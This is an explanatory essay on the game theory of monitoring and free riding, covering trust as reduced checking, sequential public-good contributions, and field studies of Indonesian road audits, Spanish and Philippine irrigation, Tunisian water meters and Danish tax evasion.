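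Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, explain that the partnership is inefficient because the partners can choose among many effort levels but see only two outcomes. Green and Porter's cartel loses profits because all its firms follow the same strategy, so a given deviation has the same effect on prices whichever firm makes it. Patient firms can avoid this loss if they can follow different strategies.

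### Private signals and paid observation

All these arrangements rely on members seeing the same signal, so that they all know when to stop cooperating. If each member sees a different signal, the threat to stop is harder to sustain. A member who expects everyone to contribute will treat a bad private signal as an error, and since the others probably did not see it, reacting would only disrupt cooperation. But if nobody reacts to bad signals, free riding is safe. Theorists have found equilibria in which patient players cooperate despite this problem, but many of these require players to randomise in precise proportions, even though they have no particular reason to do so.

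Members who must pay to observe one another face the same dilemma as an inspector, so they must look at random, and there must be some chance that they will find free riding. With repeated play, both looking and free riding become rarer. If a member can gain 12 tokens by withholding, but getting caught ends cooperation worth 12 tokens per round, then looking one time in nine is enough to offset the gain when partners expect nine more rounds, and one time in 99 is enough when they expect 99 more. A long future also gives members more reason to look, because someone who fails to notice that a partner has stopped contributing may respond wrongly for many rounds, so even a small chance that a partner has stopped can justify the fee.

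Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that theorists have proved folk theorems for games with paid observation under some conditions, such as when players can communicate or receive a random signal. These results show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that people with limited time and foresight would find them.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret and colleagues studied a simpler rule, in which players check a partner only occasionally once that partner has proved reliable. They define trust as this reduction in monitoring, which separates it from cooperation. Their simulated players interact in pairs for an average of 50 rounds. Each player gets 1 point per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and loses 0.25 points for checking what the partner did.

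A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last action, so they must check that action every round. A "trusting" player does the same until the partner's cooperative actions outnumber defections by three. After that, the trusting player cooperates every round but checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, they return to tit-for-tat for good. With a cooperative partner, a trusting player loses about 0.07 points per round to monitoring, compared with 0.25 for a tit-for-tat player.

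The model also includes players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and exploiters who cooperate until they have earned trust and then defect. The population has 100 members, who tend to copy more successful players. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting players were the most common type when monitoring costs were intermediate. Adding trusting players and exploiters to the population increased cooperation at every monitoring cost tested.

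Exploiters did badly because occasional checks catch them fairly soon. If trusting players check a quarter of the time, an exploiter can defect against one for about four rounds and earn at most 8 points, whereas continued cooperation would earn about 47. If they check only 4% of the time, the exploiter can defect for about 21 rounds and earn up to 43 points. This probably explains why less frequent checking reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

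Trust can also make cooperation more robust to mistakes. If a tit-for-tat player defects by accident, a partner who also uses tit-for-tat retaliates, and cooperation may break down for many rounds. A trusting partner often doesn't notice the defection and so doesn't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of trust was greatest when players made mistakes 2–3% of the time.

Perret and colleagues fixed the checking rate and the trust threshold in their model instead of letting them evolve. Exploiters could not wait longer before defecting, and players could never regain lost trust. The model shows that a sensible amount of trust can survive, but not that a population would arrive at it.

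### Contributors who don't know their place in line

People who each act only once can still have a reason to contribute if their choices influence those who act later. Suppose donors decide one after another whether to give to a common fund, and each sees what the previous few did. If they knew their positions, the last donor would have no successors to influence and so wouldn't give, and cooperation would unravel from there. In 2019 Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón showed that cooperation is possible if the donors don't know where they are in the sequence.

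*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (Anwar, Bruno et al., 2024) extends this model to groups. In the individual version, each of *N* people contributes one unit or nothing. The fund multiplies the contributions by *r* and divides the total equally among all *N*. Each person sees the last *m* decisions and contributes only if all of them were to contribute, so a single free rider stops everyone later from contributing.

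Take 100 people who each see the last two contributions, with *r* equal to 3. Someone who sees two contributions could be anywhere from third to last, and on average expects 48.5 people to follow. Giving one unit returns only 0.03 directly, a loss of 0.97. But withholding would also stop those 48.5 later contributions, which are worth 1.455. Giving is therefore the better choice. In general, it is worthwhile if

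*r* ≥ 2*N*/(*N* − *m* + 1).

This is always at least 2, so the method would fail in the token game, where each token produces only 1.6.

Anwar and colleagues have groups decide in sequence, with the members of each group deciding simultaneously. Each member's choice still matters because one missing contribution stops all later groups from contributing. But the required return is higher because a free rider also benefits from the rest of their own group's contributions. With 100 people in groups of ten who see only the previous group's total, *r* must be at least 2.44.

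Groups can make the threat to stop contributing after someone free rides more credible. When individuals see only one previous decision and the return is high enough, someone who sees a missing contribution may give anyway to restart cooperation, so free riders could count on being forgiven. In a group, no member can restart cooperation alone. Anwar and colleagues suggest that fundraisers could use this by contacting donors in batches and telling each batch whether the previous one met its target.

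Uncertainty about position can sustain contributions without an open-ended future, but people must still see recent contributions accurately. If each of the 100 people in the example had a 1% chance of failing to contribute by mistake, about 63% of sequences would break down before the end.

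## What do audits and local monitoring achieve in the field?

In the field, researchers seldom know what a free rider gains or what a check costs, whereas laboratory experimenters set the payoffs and see every choice. Field researchers often have to estimate the free riding itself, and they have found ways to do so in studies of public works, shared water and income tax.

### Audits of village roads

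*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road. The government gave a typical village about $8,800, and villagers elected a team to buy materials, hire workers and build the road. A dishonest team could claim for rocks it never bought or wages it never paid, and everyone who used the road would lose out.

To estimate the theft, engineers dug ten samples from each finished road, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate each road's true cost and compared it with what the team said it had spent. The researchers also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

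The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. Olken chose these villages by drawing whole subdistricts at random. This is the binding announcement of the inspector-leadership game, with a checking rate of 100%. A separate random draw, described below, gave some villages invitations to public meetings and anonymous comment forms. The table shows the share of spending that was missing:

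| Villages | Whole road | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 4% chance of an audit | 27.7% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| No invitations | 25.2% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| Invitations | 23.0% | 22.1% | 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 22.8% | 18.0% | 26.7% |

Audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending by 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third. The result is only marginally significant for the road alone (p = 0.058), but significant when drains, walls and other small works are included. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, because villages that were also audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards.

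In the token game, a check that is certain to happen ends free riding if the fine exceeds the gain, but in Olken's study about a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly with procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such evidence rarely supports a prosecution. The auditors read out their findings at a village meeting, so the main penalties were public embarrassment and lost votes. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years.

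Audits may also have shifted dishonesty towards things the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30%. Olken found some evidence that this reflected favouritism rather than relatives being more reliable workers. For example, officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs.

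An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken estimated the net benefit at about $245 after adding the value of a longer-lasting road and subtracting villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. Auditing a quarter or half of the projects might be better value, but the experiment compared only the two extremes.

### Why more villagers at the meeting changed little

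The building team had to account for its spending at three public meetings. Few ordinary villagers came, because people in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation and the village head usually decides whom to invite. In about two thirds of the villages, Olken's staff had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In half of these villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form.

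Invitations alone raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40%, but had no significant effect on total missing spending. The invitations roughly halved the share of wages that went missing, although this estimate is imprecise. They did not reduce the theft of materials, and because materials made up most of the spending, the total changed little.

Second-order free riding can explain the difference. Olken estimated that each dollar of stolen materials reduces the value of the road to the village by $3.41. A villager who prevented the theft of $100 of materials would therefore save the village $341, or about 14 cents per adult in a village of 2,500 adults. Few people would challenge a neighbour in public for 14 cents, but a labourer who exposes a false wage claim may get the wage.

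Olken gives two reasons to doubt the alternative explanation that villagers found missing wages easier to spot. First, villagers' suspicions of corruption were related to overpriced materials but not to missing wages, so they do not seem to have known more about wages. Second, the invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend the meetings. The second reason is weaker because the villages had not chosen their outside workers at random.

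Comment forms reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren took them home, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Forms distributed by the heads came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably passed them to the project's supporters. Local monitoring can therefore fail when the people under suspicion control who reports, as well as when nobody wants to take on the burden.

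### Neighbours on a canal

Farmers who share a canal have a stronger reason to watch one another. Ostrom (1990) studied irrigation systems that farmers had run for centuries, including several in eastern Spain. When water is scarce near Valencia, farmers take turns in a fixed order along the canal. Each takes as much as the crops need, then the next farmer opens a gate. Anyone who isn't ready must wait for the next rotation.

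When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is next has to be nearby anyway and can easily see what the current one is doing. The farmer finishing would like a little more time and the one waiting would like to start early, so each deters the other from taking extra water. Weissing and Ostrom's game between water takers and waiting farmers describes this situation.

Rotation reduces theft by making monitoring easier. In the simple inspection game with a reward of 15 tokens, cutting the cost of a check from 3 tokens to 0.1 reduces free riding from 20% to less than 1%.

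Records from Castellón, which had a similar system, suggest that theft was rare. Guards and farmers there brought cases that led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 farmers each had perhaps 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. If three quarters of thefts escaped notice, the true rate would still be about 3%.

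The fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. A fine smaller than the value of the stolen water should not alone deter a selfish farmer, however often anybody checks, but a farmer who was caught also lost the chance to take more water and suffered some humiliation. Ostrom argues that a small fine is enough to remind a usually honest farmer of the rules, whereas a heavy one might cause resentment if the farmer had stolen to save a crop. Long-lasting systems typically reserve harsher penalties, up to banishment, for serious or repeated offences.

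Ostrom also identified a private benefit from monitoring that the inspection game leaves out. Many farmers will obey the rules as long as most others do, and a farmer who finds a neighbour complying learns that it is safe to go on obeying. Suppose a check costs 3 tokens and this reassurance is worth 2. The inspector then needs to recover only 1 token from catching free riders, and the free-riding rate falls from 20% to about 7%. If reassurance were worth more than 3 tokens, farmers would check even if everybody complied, and full compliance could be an equilibrium. However, reassurance is probably worth less once farmers are already sure what they will find.

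Monitoring can also increase when theft becomes more tempting, as the inspection game predicts. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

### Why the users pay the guards

Guards started about two thirds of the cases in Castellón, and farmers started the rest. The accuser received a third of the fine, which gave both guards and farmers a reason to report thefts. The elected head of the system received the other two thirds.

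An inspector paid only from fines benefits when people steal. Farmers can limit this problem by hiring the guards themselves, because a lazy or corrupt guard loses them water and they can dismiss him. They are also well placed to judge his work because they spend time at the canal. In Valencia, a farmer with a complaint against a guard, an official or another farmer can take it to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral.

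Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines pay some of their officials in land. The officials' plots are at the tail end of the canal, where water arrives only if the farmers upstream leave enough. Their harvests therefore depend on how well they manage the system, much as the income of Alchian and Demsetz's owner depends on how well the team members work.

These societies also make work visible in order to prevent free riding on maintenance. A federation of nine of them rebuilds a 100-metre dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and rock whenever floods destroy it, sometimes three or four times a year. Each work team builds its own section, so the other teams can see its progress. In 1980, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid work and turned up for roughly 94% of them.

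Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they show that users can monitor themselves successfully but not how often they do. Elsewhere in the same book she describes communities that failed.

### Water meters that farmers can tamper with

Rotation works because neighbours can see an open gate, but a tampered meter is much harder to spot. Mattoussi and Seabright (2009), in *Cooperation Against Theft*, studied 49 irrigation cooperatives in northern Tunisia between 2001 and 2003. The water authority knew how much water each cooperative received, but relied on members' meters to know who had used it. If the meters together recorded less than the cooperative had received, the authority cut off its supply for a period that depended on the size of the gap. Members caught stealing shared this penalty.

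In the simplest version of their model, two farmers share the fine equally if neither is caught. Stealing a unit of water saves its price but adds half the fine to the thief's bill, so a fine of at least twice the price prevents theft without monitoring. By the same arithmetic, a cooperative of 40 would need a fine 40 times the price, which is the usual weakness of joint penalties in large groups. If the fine is between one and two times the price, the two farmers steal some water but also watch each other, because a farmer who catches the other can avoid paying for the theft.

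The data fit the model's main predictions. The gap between water delivered and water metered was larger in cooperatives with more members, higher prices or a greater distance from the village, which probably made monitoring harder. It was smaller where punishments were heavier. Heavier punishment also reduces theft in the model, even though farmers respond by monitoring less. Tsebelis's no-effect result does not apply because the farmers who monitor share in the penalty.

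Cooperatives with a serious theft problem may choose heavier punishments, which would make punishment look less effective than it is. To correct for this, Mattoussi and Seabright used differences in punishment related to the managers' education, the local population density and the size of the water source. The correction more than doubled the estimated effect of punishment. It is valid only if those factors affect theft solely through punishment. The data passed a statistical test of this assumption, but such tests cannot prove it.

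Leaking pipes could also account for some of the missing water. Mattoussi and Seabright reply that leakage does not depend on prices. This is a good argument, but the price effect was no longer significant when they compared each cooperative only with itself over time, perhaps because they had at most three years of data. The study is reasonable evidence that theft responds to incentives, but it does not show exactly how much water farmers stole.

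### Income that somebody else reports

Tax authorities can often learn a person's income without an audit, because employers and banks report it separately. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much this matters in an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the others. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

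The audits found that taxpayers had hidden about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so evasion was low overall. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to prevent.

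In the inspection game, the chance of detection can explain this contrast. Suppose hiding some income saves 40 tokens in tax, and anyone caught must pay the tax and a fine of another 40. Evasion is then unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeds one half. When an employer has reported the same income, a computer can almost always detect the mismatch. For self-reported income, the authority has to pay for an audit, and a 5% chance of one would be far too low to deter a selfish taxpayer.

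Most people in Denmark may therefore be unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on their taxes. But inability does not fully explain their compliance, since taxpayers also declared more than half of their self-reported income. They may have overestimated the risk of an audit, feared penalties other than the fine, or wanted to be honest.

Third-party reports are a cheap form of verification, but they depend on somebody who knows the truth and has little reason to hide it. An employer reporting its payroll meets this condition better than a customer who gets a discount for paying in cash.

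### Why field data rarely identify a mixed equilibrium

A direct test of the inspection game would change only the inspector's reward, as Rauhut did in the laboratory, and measure how often each side checks and free rides. None of these field studies could do this:

| Setting | Closest game | What researchers observed | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian roads | Audits announced in advance; monitoring by villagers as a public good | Audit rate, estimated theft | Chance that an audit exposes theft, penalty that officials feared |
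| Spanish canals | Repeated inspection game between neighbours | Fines, who made each accusation | Undetected theft, frequency of checks, cost of a lost reputation |
| Tunisian meters | Group penalty with peer monitoring | Missing water, price, official penalty | Leaks, frequency of checks |
| Danish taxes | Announced audits, with a second report for most income | Evasion that auditors could find, audit threats | Risk that taxpayers expected, income that auditors missed |

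The experiments in Indonesia and Denmark set the audit rate or the threat of an audit externally. This makes their estimates of how potential free riders respond to an inspector convincing, but it also means they do not show how the inspector responds to potential free riders.

The Indonesian results count against the simplest version of the game. If an audit rate of 4% had left officials indifferent between honesty and theft, raising it to 100% would have made the expected penalty 25 times as large, and theft should have stopped. Yet missing spending fell by less than a third. Officials could choose how much to steal and how well to hide it, whereas in the simple game they can only steal or be honest.

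Historical records have a different weakness, because they count only the thefts that were detected. Castellón's recorded rate of 0.8% could mean that farmers stole 1.6% of the time and were caught half the time, or that they stole 8% of the time and were caught one time in ten. The records may also reflect quarrels. In 1486 one farmer made five accusations of theft and faced 13, and more than half of these cases were between members of two families.

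The Castellón books do provide some evidence about who broke the rules. If all 1,000 farmers had been equally likely to receive each of the year's fines, almost certainly nobody would have received more than five. But about 4% of those fined were involved in more than five cases. Some farmers therefore probably broke the rules more often than others, rather than all randomising at the same rate, although guards and neighbours may also have watched known offenders more closely.
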